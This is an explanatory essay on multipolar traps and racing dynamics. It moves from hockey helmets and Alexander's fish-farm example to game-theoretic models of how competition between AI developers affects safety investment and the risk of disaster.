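# Racing dynamics and multipolar traps: how competition can stop states and firms from slowing down or speaking openly about shared risks

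## What a multipolar trap is

In a multipolar trap, several competitors each give up something they all value because anyone who keeps it falls behind, and all of them end up worse off than if nobody had given it up. Economists have long studied such situations as collective action problems, and the usual examples are overfishing and arms races. The newer name spread through *Meditations on Moloch*, a 2014 essay by the American blogger Scott Alexander, which also gave the traps the nickname "Moloch". Many people now use the idea to explain why the companies and governments building the most capable AI systems do not slow down, even though some of their own leaders warn of a danger to everyone. This explanation may be right, but it combines several claims that are easier to separate in a smaller case.

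### Hockey players without helmets

In 1969 a blow from a hockey stick injured the brain of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins. Few professionals wore helmets then, and his injury did not immediately change that. Don Awrey, shaken by seeing Green hurt, said he would wear one from then on, but the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) notes in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* that he still played without one. Schelling cites the reasons players gave in Newsweek. The Chicago star Bobby Hull blamed vanity, many players believed a helmet would make them play worse, and others feared ridicule from opponents. One player said that going without a helmet was foolish, that he did it "because the other guys don't" wear one, and that "nobody would mind" if the league made everyone wear them.

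Suppose a hockey player thinks that skating without a helmet gives a slight edge. Leaving the helmet off avoids a disadvantage if opponents are bareheaded and gains an advantage if they wear helmets, so a player competing for a place on the team leaves it off either way. But when every player does the same, nobody gains an edge, and they all risk an injury like Green's. Each player therefore has good reason to vote for a rule that requires helmets, and according to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), players almost always favour the rule in secret ballots. The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory for new players in 1979.

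### Moloch and the fish farms

Alexander collected fourteen cases that follow a similar pattern, including countries that pour money into missiles they never fire and rats on a crowded island that give up art to look for food. In each, actors competing for something get a chance to gain more of it by sacrificing some other value. Those who take the chance prosper and the rest lose out. In the end, everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but the sacrificed value is gone.

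The nickname comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", whose second part rails against Moloch. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* explains that Moloch was an Ammonite god in the Hebrew Bible, said to have demanded the sacrifice of children. In Alexander's version, the god always offers power in return for whatever you love most. He means this as a figure of speech. Picturing a demon behind the system highlights that no one actually chose the result and hardly anyone wants it.

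The clearest of the fourteen cases comes from a longer argument against libertarianism, which Alexander later reposted on his blog, Slate Star Codex, as *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017). A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so if all thousand pollute, none of them earns anything. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month to run. If all the farms run filters, each earns $700. Then a farmer called Steve turns his filter off. The table is calculated from Alexander's figures.

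| Farms without a filter | A farm with a filter earns | A farm without one earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 (Steve) | $699 | $999 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 999 | –$299 | $1 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

A farmer who switches off their filter saves $300 and loses $1 to the extra waste, a gain of $299 whatever the others do. The other 999 farms lose $1 each. Every farmer has the same incentive, so they switch off their filters one after another. By the time 400 filters are off, even the polluters earn less than they did when everyone filtered. Steve then proposes a pact to use filters. Everyone signs except Mike, who earns $999 while the signatories earn $699, and the pact collapses as the first arrangement did. Dividing the lake into private plots would not help, because waste drifts across boundaries. Alexander's solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten anyone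 who does not filter.

A multipolar trap needs several actors, an advantage for whoever sacrifices the shared value, and no authority that can force them all to protect it. Removing any one of these conditions would free the farmers. A single owner of all thousand farms would run the filters, because the owner would bear the $999 of damage. If the filters paid for themselves, each farmer would run them voluntarily. If a king or a court could fine the farmers, they would run the filters to avoid the fine.

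Restraint can benefit a group even if some competitors don't join. Schelling defines a number, *k*, as the size of the smallest group whose members do better by all holding back than they would if nobody did, even while everyone outside the group carries on. On the lake, *k* is 301. If 301 farms filter and 699 pollute, the filterers earn $1 each instead of nothing. They would resent the polluters, who earn $301, and each of them could still gain $299 by leaving, so the group needs some way to keep its members from leaving. Whaling may be different. Schelling points out that if enough ships hunt without limit, no number of restrained whalers will be better off for their restraint.

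### The games underneath

Game theorists describe these situations with a few simple models. In the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects apart and press each to inform on the other. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both inform, each serves five. If only one informs, that suspect goes free and the other serves ten. Each suspect does better by informing, whatever the other does, so both inform and serve five years instead of one. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The thousand polluting farms are also in a Nash equilibrium. The podcast Clearer Thinking describes Moloch as a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

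An externality is a cost that an actor imposes on others and does not take into account. Schelling uses the idea to define a prisoner's dilemma as a situation in which a choice has opposite effects on the chooser and on everyone else, and the effect on everyone else is larger. A farmer who turns off the filter gains $299, while the other farmers lose $999 in total.

In a stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. A share of the stag is worth more than a hare, but a hunter who tries for the stag alone catches nothing. Each hunter therefore wants to cooperate if, and only if, they expect the other to. The game has two Nash equilibria, one in which both hunt the stag and one in which both hunt hares, and which one they reach depends on whether they trust each other.

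The choice to wear a hockey helmet is a prisoner's dilemma for a player who wants the edge from going without, but it looks more like a stag hunt for one who goes without because the others do or because he fears being laughed at. Players in a stag hunt only have to be convinced that the others will cooperate, and then nobody wants to defect. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone has to keep monitoring them indefinitely. Many hockey players chose to wear helmets before the league required them, which fits the stag hunt better.

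Actors in a multipolar trap would vote for a rule that restrained them all, as the hockey players vote for the helmet rule. Greed or ignorance alone does not make a trap. Slate Star Codex gives the example of an incompetent wasp farmer whose insects sting the whole neighbourhood. This is an externality but not a trap, because the farmer would vote against a ban on wasps. The vote is a useful test because the two kinds of actor can look identical from outside. Alexander imagines a sweatshop owner who would gladly pay more but would lose the business to cheaper rivals. A long reply on the economics blog Nintil suggests that real owners may not care much about their workers, in which case they pay low wages by choice and there is no trap. Similarly, a company that says it races only because its rivals do could be trapped, or it could be racing because it wants to.

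One of Alexander's fourteen cases is an auction for a dollar bill in which the losing bidder also has to pay, so people can end up bidding far more than a dollar. Nintil observes that this stops as soon as somebody explains the rules, which suggests that the cause is ignorance. Explaining the lake to the fish farmers would change nothing, because they can all already work out what each choice would earn them.

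### What holds traps back

Not every trap plays out as fully as the one on the lake, and Alexander gives four reasons why so much of what people value has survived. The first is spare resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it have plenty to eat until their numbers catch up with the food. People in rich times can likewise pursue art and kindness that give them no competitive advantage. The second is physical limits. A slaveholder who denies slaves food and sleep soon gets less work out of them. The third is that some competitions can only be won by pleasing people. A coffee plantation has to grow coffee that customers like and offer terms that workers will accept, and a politician has to satisfy voters. The fourth is coordination, by which he means an agreement with some way of enforcing it. Governments, guilds, schools and circles of friends all provide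 this.

Alexander fears that technology will wear all four away. A plantation with a machine that picks coffee more cheaply than people do no longer needs to keep its workers content. Better propaganda lets a politician win votes without serving voters. If someone could copy workers as easily as software, the copies would multiply until they had used up any surplus. He grants that the internet helps people organise, but says that untraceable markets allow some trades that no authority can stop, and that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would be more powerful than everyone trying to coordinate against it. He concludes that only a superintelligence that shares human values could end the traps for good.

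This argument rests on examples, and there are counterexamples. Reconnaissance satellites let the United States and the Soviet Union count each other's missile silos, which allowed them to sign treaties that neither could otherwise have checked. The proposed cure, a good superintelligence, also gives people a very strong reason to race if they believe that they would build a good one and that their rivals might not.

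### The case against Moloch

Nintil mainly objects that Alexander assumes people are wholly selfish, and that the outlook is much less bleak if they are only 95 per cent selfish. Most real-life dilemmas also repeat, so someone who cheats once loses the others' cooperation later. Actual prisoners often cooperated when researchers had them play the prisoner's dilemma. Studies of pollution control have not found the race to the bottom that the simple model predicts, though at least one study found some evidence of it in employment protection.

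Nintil also proposes a way out for the fish farmers, a contract to run filters that binds nobody until all thousand have signed. A farmer who refuses gains nothing, because the deal fails and the lake stays polluted, while signing earns $700. Once the contract is in force, a court fines anyone who turns off their filter. This stops Mike's trick, but every farmer has a veto, so any of them can demand payment for signing. Nintil acknowledges this problem and leaves it to the courts. That is a large concession, because a court that can fine a farmer is doing the job of the King of the Lake, and there is usually no such court to enforce agreements between sovereign states.

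The strongest evidence against Alexander's pessimism comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities that had managed shared land, water and fish for generations without a ruler imposing rules or a division into private plots. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule on record since 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter, and the official who fined offenders kept half of each fine. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day, so everyone had a turn at the best places. If someone took a spot out of turn, the fisher assigned to it that day would find them there.

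Alexander had already answered a version of this objection on Slate Star Codex. He replied "Empirically, no" to the suggestion that fish farmers would keep their pact voluntarily, and pointed to the collapse of the northern cod off Canada, where fishermen heard the warnings but would not hold back while competitors caught the fish they left. The example is weaker than it looks, because Canada did set quotas in the years before the collapse but set them too high, partly because its scientists had overestimated the stock. Ignorance and bad regulation were therefore at least as much to blame as a trap. Alexander gives a better answer in the essay. He counts social codes and traditions among the things that keep people out of traps, but adds that the institutions behind them consist of people who compete for jobs and status, and that outsiders who ignore a community's rules can still overwhelm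 it.

On this reading, Ostrom's villages fit the theory, because they had agreements and enforcement and had built both themselves. Scholars still dispute how often competitors can do this with no power above them. Ostrom's communities were fairly small, from about 50 to 15,000 people, and their members knew who belonged and could see what their neighbours were doing. The leading AI developers are few enough to meet the condition on size, but it is much less certain that they can see what their rivals are doing.

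### Three separate claims

People who call the AI race a multipolar trap may mean that rivals cannot slow down, that they cannot speak openly about the danger, or that they cannot agree on limits. The lake example supports the claim about slowing down, because no farmer can afford to filter alone. It doesn't support the claim about speaking openly, because Steve goes from farm to farm explaining the problem and loses nothing by it. The hockey players also spoke openly to Newsweek.

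A multipolar trap needs a further mechanism to keep people silent, and in one of Alexander's illustrations that mechanism is punishment by other citizens. He imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must kill anyone who disobeys or speaks against the rule. Everybody hates the system, yet it lasts. Nintil doubts that it would, because how long such a silence lasts depends on whether people punish the first person who speaks out. Somebody would complain at a family dinner, the family would not kill one of its own, and the dissent would become common knowledge (something everyone knows and knows that the others know), first within the family and then among friends.

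All but one of the farmers readily sign the pact, but it fails because nobody can enforce it. So "they cannot agree" may mean that rivals cannot reach a bargain or that they cannot keep one, and inspectors would help only with the second problem. One claim can also be true without the others. If a company publishes a frank warning but keeps building at full speed, that is evidence against the claim that competition stops firms from speaking openly, but not against the claim that it stops them from slowing down.

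## The race as a single decision: payoffs and safety

A fish farmer gains by switching off the filter whatever the others do. An AI developer who drops precautions to get ahead of a rival may also gain, but the resulting AI could also ruin the developer. If that is likely enough, racing is a bad choice even for a purely selfish developer. The claim that rivals cannot slow down therefore depends partly on how likely disaster is and how much better it is to win than to lose. The simplest models treat the race as a single decision that all sides make at once, without seeing what the others choose.

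### One table, several games

Suppose two rivals can each race to build AI or hold back, building it slowly enough to be safe. Each side values its own safe win at 1, its rival's safe win at 0.2, and disaster at 0. If both hold back, each is equally likely to win, so each receives 0.6 on average. A side that races alone always finishes first but causes disaster with probability *p*, so it receives 1 − *p* on average, and the side that held back receives 0.2(1 − *p*). If both race, the probability of disaster is *q* and each is again equally likely to win, so each receives 0.6(1 − *q*) on average. These invented values show how the game changes with the risk of disaster.

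| Chance of disaster | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back while the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| *p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| *p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

When the risks are lowest, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives a payoff of 0.9 instead of 0.6 against a rival who holds back, and 0.42 instead of 0.18 against a rival who races. Both sides therefore race, and each gets 0.42 instead of the 0.6 it would have had if both had held back.

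When *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.7, the same table becomes a stag hunt. Neither side wants to start a race, because racing alone has a payoff of only 0.5, but a side that expects its rival to race does better by joining in. If *q* rises to 0.9, joining in makes disaster almost certain, so holding back is better whatever the rival does.

These results come from two comparisons. Racing against a rival who holds back is better only if *p* is below 0.4. Joining a rival who is already racing is better unless it cuts the chance of survival to less than a third of what it was. The two comparisons can also produce a game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. If *p* is 0.3 and *q* is 0.8, each side does better by racing if the other holds back (0.7 against 0.6) and by holding back if the other races (0.14 against 0.12), so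 the stable outcome is for exactly one of them to race.

### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Opponents of a pause often describe something like the first row of the table. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms-control deal around superintelligence would be extremely unstable because the incentive to break it and win is too great. In 2026 the commentator Hunter Ash contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, which a country can build without firing and which deter its rivals because it could retaliate. Ash argued that if the people who fear superintelligence are right, building a superintelligence amounts to firing it, so a country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is well above 50 per cent.

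Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, had already questioned the comparison with an arms race. Grace starts with a game in which weapons cost one unit to build and a side that has them alone takes ten units from the other. Building is the better choice whatever the other side does. Grace then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that both sides lose everything they have, which is also ten units. Building alone now loses one unit on average, because the builder pays the cost and is as likely to lose ten units as to gain ten, whereas neither side loses anything if neither builds. If the other side builds, building too loses six units on average and abstaining loses ten, so each side does best by matching the other. With these payoffs, building is again always the better choice if the chance of disaster is below 45 per cent, and above 90 per cent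 neither side would build even if the other did.

A philosophy teacher generalised the point in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong that answers Aschenbrenner and Ash. Let *W* be how much better winning is than a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, and *D* how much worse disaster is than that world. Racing alone then beats mutual restraint only if

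*p* < *W* / (*W* + *D*).

If disaster is as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 50 per cent, close to Ash's figure. If disaster is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1 per cent. In the payoff table, disaster is 0.6 worse than mutual restraint and victory is 0.4 better, so the same rule gives a threshold of 0.4. The formula does not include how much a side would suffer by losing the race, which affects how much each side fears being left behind but not whether anyone gains by starting.

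A reader of the post replied that *W* might be enormous. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may think a quick victory would let them live more or less for ever instead of dying. Such a person could rationally accept a high risk, and would be in a prisoner's dilemma with anyone who felt the same.

As the LessWrong author concedes, the same is true of anyone who thinks disaster unlikely. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research institute RAND, reaches the same result. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all kinds of work. In the paper's model, two countries choose between a baseline programme and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Being first is worth *A*, being second is worth *B*, and a baseline country has a chance *x* of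 beating an accelerated one. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) but loses *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, both going slowly and both accelerating are Nash equilibria, as in a stag hunt.

So the two camps mostly agree about the logic and disagree about the numbers. Writers who assume a prisoner's dilemma at the outset skip that disagreement. For example, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which both would grow fastest by cooperating but each does better by sabotaging the other.

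The competitors' behavior does not show whether the payoffs favor racing. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares them to chess champions playing fiercely in a hall where all the prizes are for checkers. It also compares them to rival cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can. Each horse may hold treasure or soldiers, and the fact that other cities are pulling is a poor reason to want the biggest one. Companies and governments cite the race to justify putting other people at risk, but that justification fails if racing does not serve even their own interests.

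### Why a stag hunt can still end in a race

Even if the game is a stag hunt, the players may still race, because mutual racing is also an equilibrium. For this reason, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma" in *The Manhattan Trap*. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They argue that these assumptions also imply that a race would be extremely dangerous, so rational states should prefer to cooperate if they can trust each other.

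How much trust the two sides need depends on how much danger the second racer adds. In the RAND and LessWrong models, the second racer adds none, because the full risk is present once one side races. Joining in at least gives the other side a chance of winning, so racing is always its better response. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents the most extreme version of this result. In its model of a race over time, the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on whether a player delays or deploys.

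Holding back alone can make sense if the careful side still has some chance of winning, because a careful winner prevents the disaster. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, include this possibility. A state that races in their model accepts a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence if it wins. Take two equally capable states, a prize that goes entirely to the winner, and a modest amount of luck (a value of 0.1 for what they call technological uncertainty). A state that pauses while the other races still wins about 18 per cent of the time. According to their formulas:

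- If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race.
- If it is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, the game is a stag hunt.
- If it is worse than that, each state pauses even if the other races.

When one state is ahead, it may have enough of a lead to pause, while the laggard may see a chance to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion", and it weakens the case for asking the leader to slow down first.

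They also argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because states increasingly perceive the danger. Their evidence is much weaker than their algebra. It consists of expert statements, opinion polls, summits and new safety institutes, none of which shows how a government would weigh losing control of AI against winning the race. They also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

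### Beliefs choose the game

Nobody knows *p* or *q*, so each side acts on its own estimates, and one side's underestimate can be enough to make both race. Suppose the true risks are 0.5 and 0.7, which make the game a stag hunt, but one side believes they are 0.1 and 0.3. That side will race whatever it expects its rival to do. The better-informed side knows that both would do better by holding back, but it expects its rival to race, so it races too, for a payoff of 0.18 instead of 0.1.

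Two sides that both believe in the danger can still end up racing if each suspects that the other doesn't. With these risks, holding back is the better choice for a side only if it thinks its rival is more than about 44 per cent likely to do the same. Each side therefore also has to believe that the other believes in the danger, and whether they can convince each other by talking is a separate problem.

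The RAND model leaves this out by assuming that both countries have the same information and perceive the same risks. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that states act on perceived rather than real risk, but leave differing beliefs for future work. This omission makes the arguments on both sides of the dispute look stronger than they are. People who call the race a stag hunt usually base the payoffs on their own estimate of the danger, but the decisions depend on the estimates of the people running the companies and governments.

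Low estimates do not always make racing rational, though, because each side has more options than racing or holding back. In a spreadsheet model that accompanies the 2022 post, Grace lets each side divide its effort between speed and safety, and lets one side's safety work partly protect the other. In one example, unaligned AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, the opponent puts everything into speed, and a side that puts everything into safety has no chance of winning. The opponent is also somewhat more likely to misuse victory. The best choice is still to put everything into safety, because half of that work carries over to the opponent's AI. Grace says the models probably aren't very good. The result depends heavily on that fraction, and a secretive or dismissive rival might use far less of another side's research.

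### How much safety racers give up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduces the model that most later work starts from. Each team has a capability, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

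A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When a rival wins safely, the other teams each get 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with enmity 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution rarely changes who wins if µ is 10, but nearly always does if µ is 0.1.

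The risk depends on what the teams know. Take two teams with enmity 1 and a µ of 1.5.

In the first case, neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both choose the same safety level, so each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. A win is worth *s* to it, so it gains ε*s*/µ. But the wins it would have had anyway become more dangerous, so it loses ε/2. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = µ/2, or 0.75, and the chance of disaster is then 0.25. For *n* teams with enmity *e*, the safety level is µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

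In the second case, each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. A team with capability *x* now chooses a safety level of *x*/2, so weak teams take the greatest risks. The more capable team always wins. Capabilities are random between 0 and 1.5, so the winner's capability averages 1. Its safety level therefore averages 0.5, and the average chance of disaster is also 0.5.

In the third case, everyone's capability is public, and only the gap between the two teams matters. A runner-up who trails by a gap Δ can overtake a leader with safety *s* by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. At enmity 1, losing is worth nothing to the runner-up, so it will try this whenever *s* − Δ is above zero. The leader therefore has to lower its safety to Δ. The runner-up could then win only by giving up all safety, which would gain it nothing. (With lower enmity, the leader can choose Δ/*e*.)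 The average gap is 0.5, but safety is capped at 1 even when the gap is larger, so the leader's average safety is a little less than 0.5 and the chance of disaster is about 0.52.

The table gives further results from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
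| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

The teams are safest when they know nothing, because better information helps each team compete. This is surprising, since information usually helps people make better decisions.

When teams don't know their own capabilities, they all choose the same safety level, so their scores differ by as much as their capabilities do. When each team knows its own capability, stronger teams use half of their extra capability to be safer. This halves the gaps between scores, so a team that cuts safety by a given amount overtakes twice as many possible rivals, which makes the cut more tempting.

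When competitors know each other's capabilities, some races become safer and others much more dangerous. If the capabilities are 1.4 and 0.2, the runner-up cannot win and the leader can take every precaution. If they are 1.2 and 0.9, the leader has to drop to a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. The same leader would have chosen a safety level of 0.6 if it had not known how close its rival was.

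When µ is high, most of the risk comes from close races. With private information, a dangerous win requires every team to be weak, which quickly becomes very unlikely as µ grows. With public information, the top two teams only have to be closely matched. When µ is 3, disaster is twice as likely with public information as with private.

The order reverses when µ and enmity are both low, as in the table's third row. A runner-up who can see the gap and does not much mind losing stops trying to catch up, whereas one who cannot see it keeps competing. Under the formulas, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety when capabilities are public, as long as safety stays below the maximum, but raises it by only a third when they are private.

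These results concern what teams know about one another's capability. Every team in the model knows exactly how dangerous its choices are, so the model gives companies a reason to keep quiet about their progress but not about the danger.

It also suggests that rivals could reduce the risk by sharing the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. This shrinks the gap between winning and losing, which has the same effect on safety as lower enmity. Suppose the winner must give away half, and the firms consider donations 40 per cent as bad as a disaster because the money goes to someone else's priorities. Effective enmity then falls from 1 to 0.625. With two teams, public information and a µ of 1.5, the chance of disaster drops from 0.52 to 0.36. Bova and colleagues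 recognise that a firm rich enough to owe the money might also be powerful enough to escape paying it.

### Luck and the loser's mistakes

In the original model, the highest score always wins, so even a tiny cut in safety can decide a close race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces this rule with a lottery that favours the higher score. A number called decisiveness sets how strongly. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 52 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 1, 65 per cent if it is 6, and 99 per cent if it is 50.

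More luck generally makes the race safer, because cutting corners does less to improve the chance of winning. It also weakens the case for secrecy. With a µ of 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is above 6. Below that, a narrow lead no longer decides who wins, so leaders with close rivals have less reason to drop their precautions, and the benefit of discouraging distant rivals matters more. Having no information is still at least as safe as having private information at every level of decisiveness.

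It would therefore help to know how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology improves on an existing one and low when researchers still have to search for an idea that works, but they admit decisiveness is hard to measure.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use two Cold War cases to illustrate the role of information. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40, and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, publicly revealed a narrow Soviet lead in satellites, and the Americans hurried to catch up. They interpret the first case as a state racing because it doesn't know how far behind it is, and the second as a state racing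 because it knows it is close. Both readings are plausible, but the cases mainly show the United States speeding up and provide little evidence of how much safety it sacrificed, which is what the model is about.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, since losers run dangerous tests too. If the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, a state that cuts its own safety bears less of the consequences, because its rival's precautions still provide half the protection. With enmity of 0.9 and no information about capabilities, states that were already cutting corners choose only 55 per cent of the safety they would choose if only the winner could cause a disaster.

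### More competitors

Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster in the Armstrong model. With enmity of 1, a µ of 1.5 and no information, going from two teams to five raises it from 0.25 to 0.70. The exception is when capabilities are private and µ is high, because then only weak teams take risks, and the winner among many teams is unlikely to be weak. With enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 4, for example, five teams are slightly safer than two.

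Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model how the number of competitors affects a race in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, each devotes a larger fraction to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

In the model, above a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firms themselves, yet they still race. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a firm that drops out would suffer from a rival's disaster anyway, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. On this account, an executive could sincerely warn that AI may be catastrophic and ask for regulation of the whole industry while still spending billions on development, without being inconsistent. This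 doesn't prove that any particular executive is sincere, since one who only wanted to look responsible might do the same.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also raises the risk of disaster when there are many firms, but lowers it when there are few, because they spend enough of the extra resources on safety. Restricting access to computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with only a few firms.

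Unilateral restraint is also more promising in this model than in the lake example, where one farmer's filter doesn't change anyone else's incentives. If one AI firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its rivals' best response is to slow down too, and all of them may be better off. But a public promise that the firm can quietly drop would not change its rivals' calculations.

### What these results depend on

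All these models assume that safety slows development. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each unit of safety takes exactly one unit off a team's score. Some safety work also makes AI more useful, for example by making it follow instructions more reliably, and a firm would do that work even without an agreement. The models apply best to precautions that only delay a product, such as a long period of testing before release.

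The models also differ in what holding back means. The RAND model assumes that one of the two countries will certainly develop AGI, and in the Armstrong model one of the teams always builds its AI. These models can therefore address how carefully rivals build AI, but not whether they would agree not to build it. The meaning of holding back also affects the payoff table. Suppose it meant giving up advanced AI, and both rivals valued that at 0.3 instead of 0.6. Racing alone would then be worthwhile at any *p* below 0.7. With the low risks in the table's first row, both would get 0.42 from a race, more than from mutual restraint. They would vote against a rule against racing, so they would not be in a trap by the test of the hockey players.

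Armstrong and colleagues limit enmity to 1, which means that nobody prefers a disaster to a rival's victory. They mention that some teams might hate each other enough to prefer disaster, but they don't model that case. The models also treat each competitor as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American government has to win elections every few years, so a policy that is good for the country in the long run may be bad for the politicians who would have to adopt it.

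Finally, each side in the model chooses only once. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, each lowering its safety a little in response to the others. But teams that can see one another cutting corners can also respond in other ways, such as by waiting, and a single-decision model leaves those responses out.

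## The race over time: when rivals slow down by themselves

A firm that can watch its rival can slow down, see whether the rival follows, and speed up again if it doesn't. Starting a race also looks less attractive if the other side will join in at once. In some recent models of such races over time, rivals hold back without any government forcing them to, while in others they head for disaster even though they all foresee it.

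### A threshold that rises

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow AI development to a safe pace of their own accord. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability *A* is the total progress it has made. Safety research and institutions can cope with AI up to a threshold *X*, which rises at a fixed speed *g*, slower than a racing firm. The danger depends on *D*, the distance between the more capable firm and the threshold. There is no danger if that firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard (the rate at which disaster occurs, given that it has not happened yet) is

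λ(*D*) = λ₀ + φ(*D*).

Here λ₀ is a jump in risk at the threshold, and φ is any further risk that comes with distance. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, firm *i* with rival *j* earns profit at the rate

exp(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ).

A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β. Development itself costs nothing.

Suppose both firms are at the threshold. If they pace, they move at speed *g*, stay at the threshold and face no hazard. If they race, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), but both face the hazard. When the hazard is smaller than this extra growth, racing is worth the risk, so pacing cannot last.

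Suppose one firm is slightly ahead and its rival will race whatever happens. The leader can avoid the danger for a while by slowing to speed *g*. The rival's progress will hurt it either way, so by slowing down it gives up the full (1 − *g*)α in growth from its own progress. It slows down only if the hazard is greater than this loss.

The two cutoffs create three regions:

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race.
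- If it is between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing everywhere is not.

When the risk grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the growing risk.

This example uses α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, which give cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. The table applies the formulas to a hazard that is the same at every distance above the threshold. Payoffs are relative to a firm's initial rate of profit, and the time units are arbitrary.

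| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Possible outcomes | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | Racing | – |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.38 | Racing or pacing | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.34 | Racing or pacing | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | Pacing | Any |

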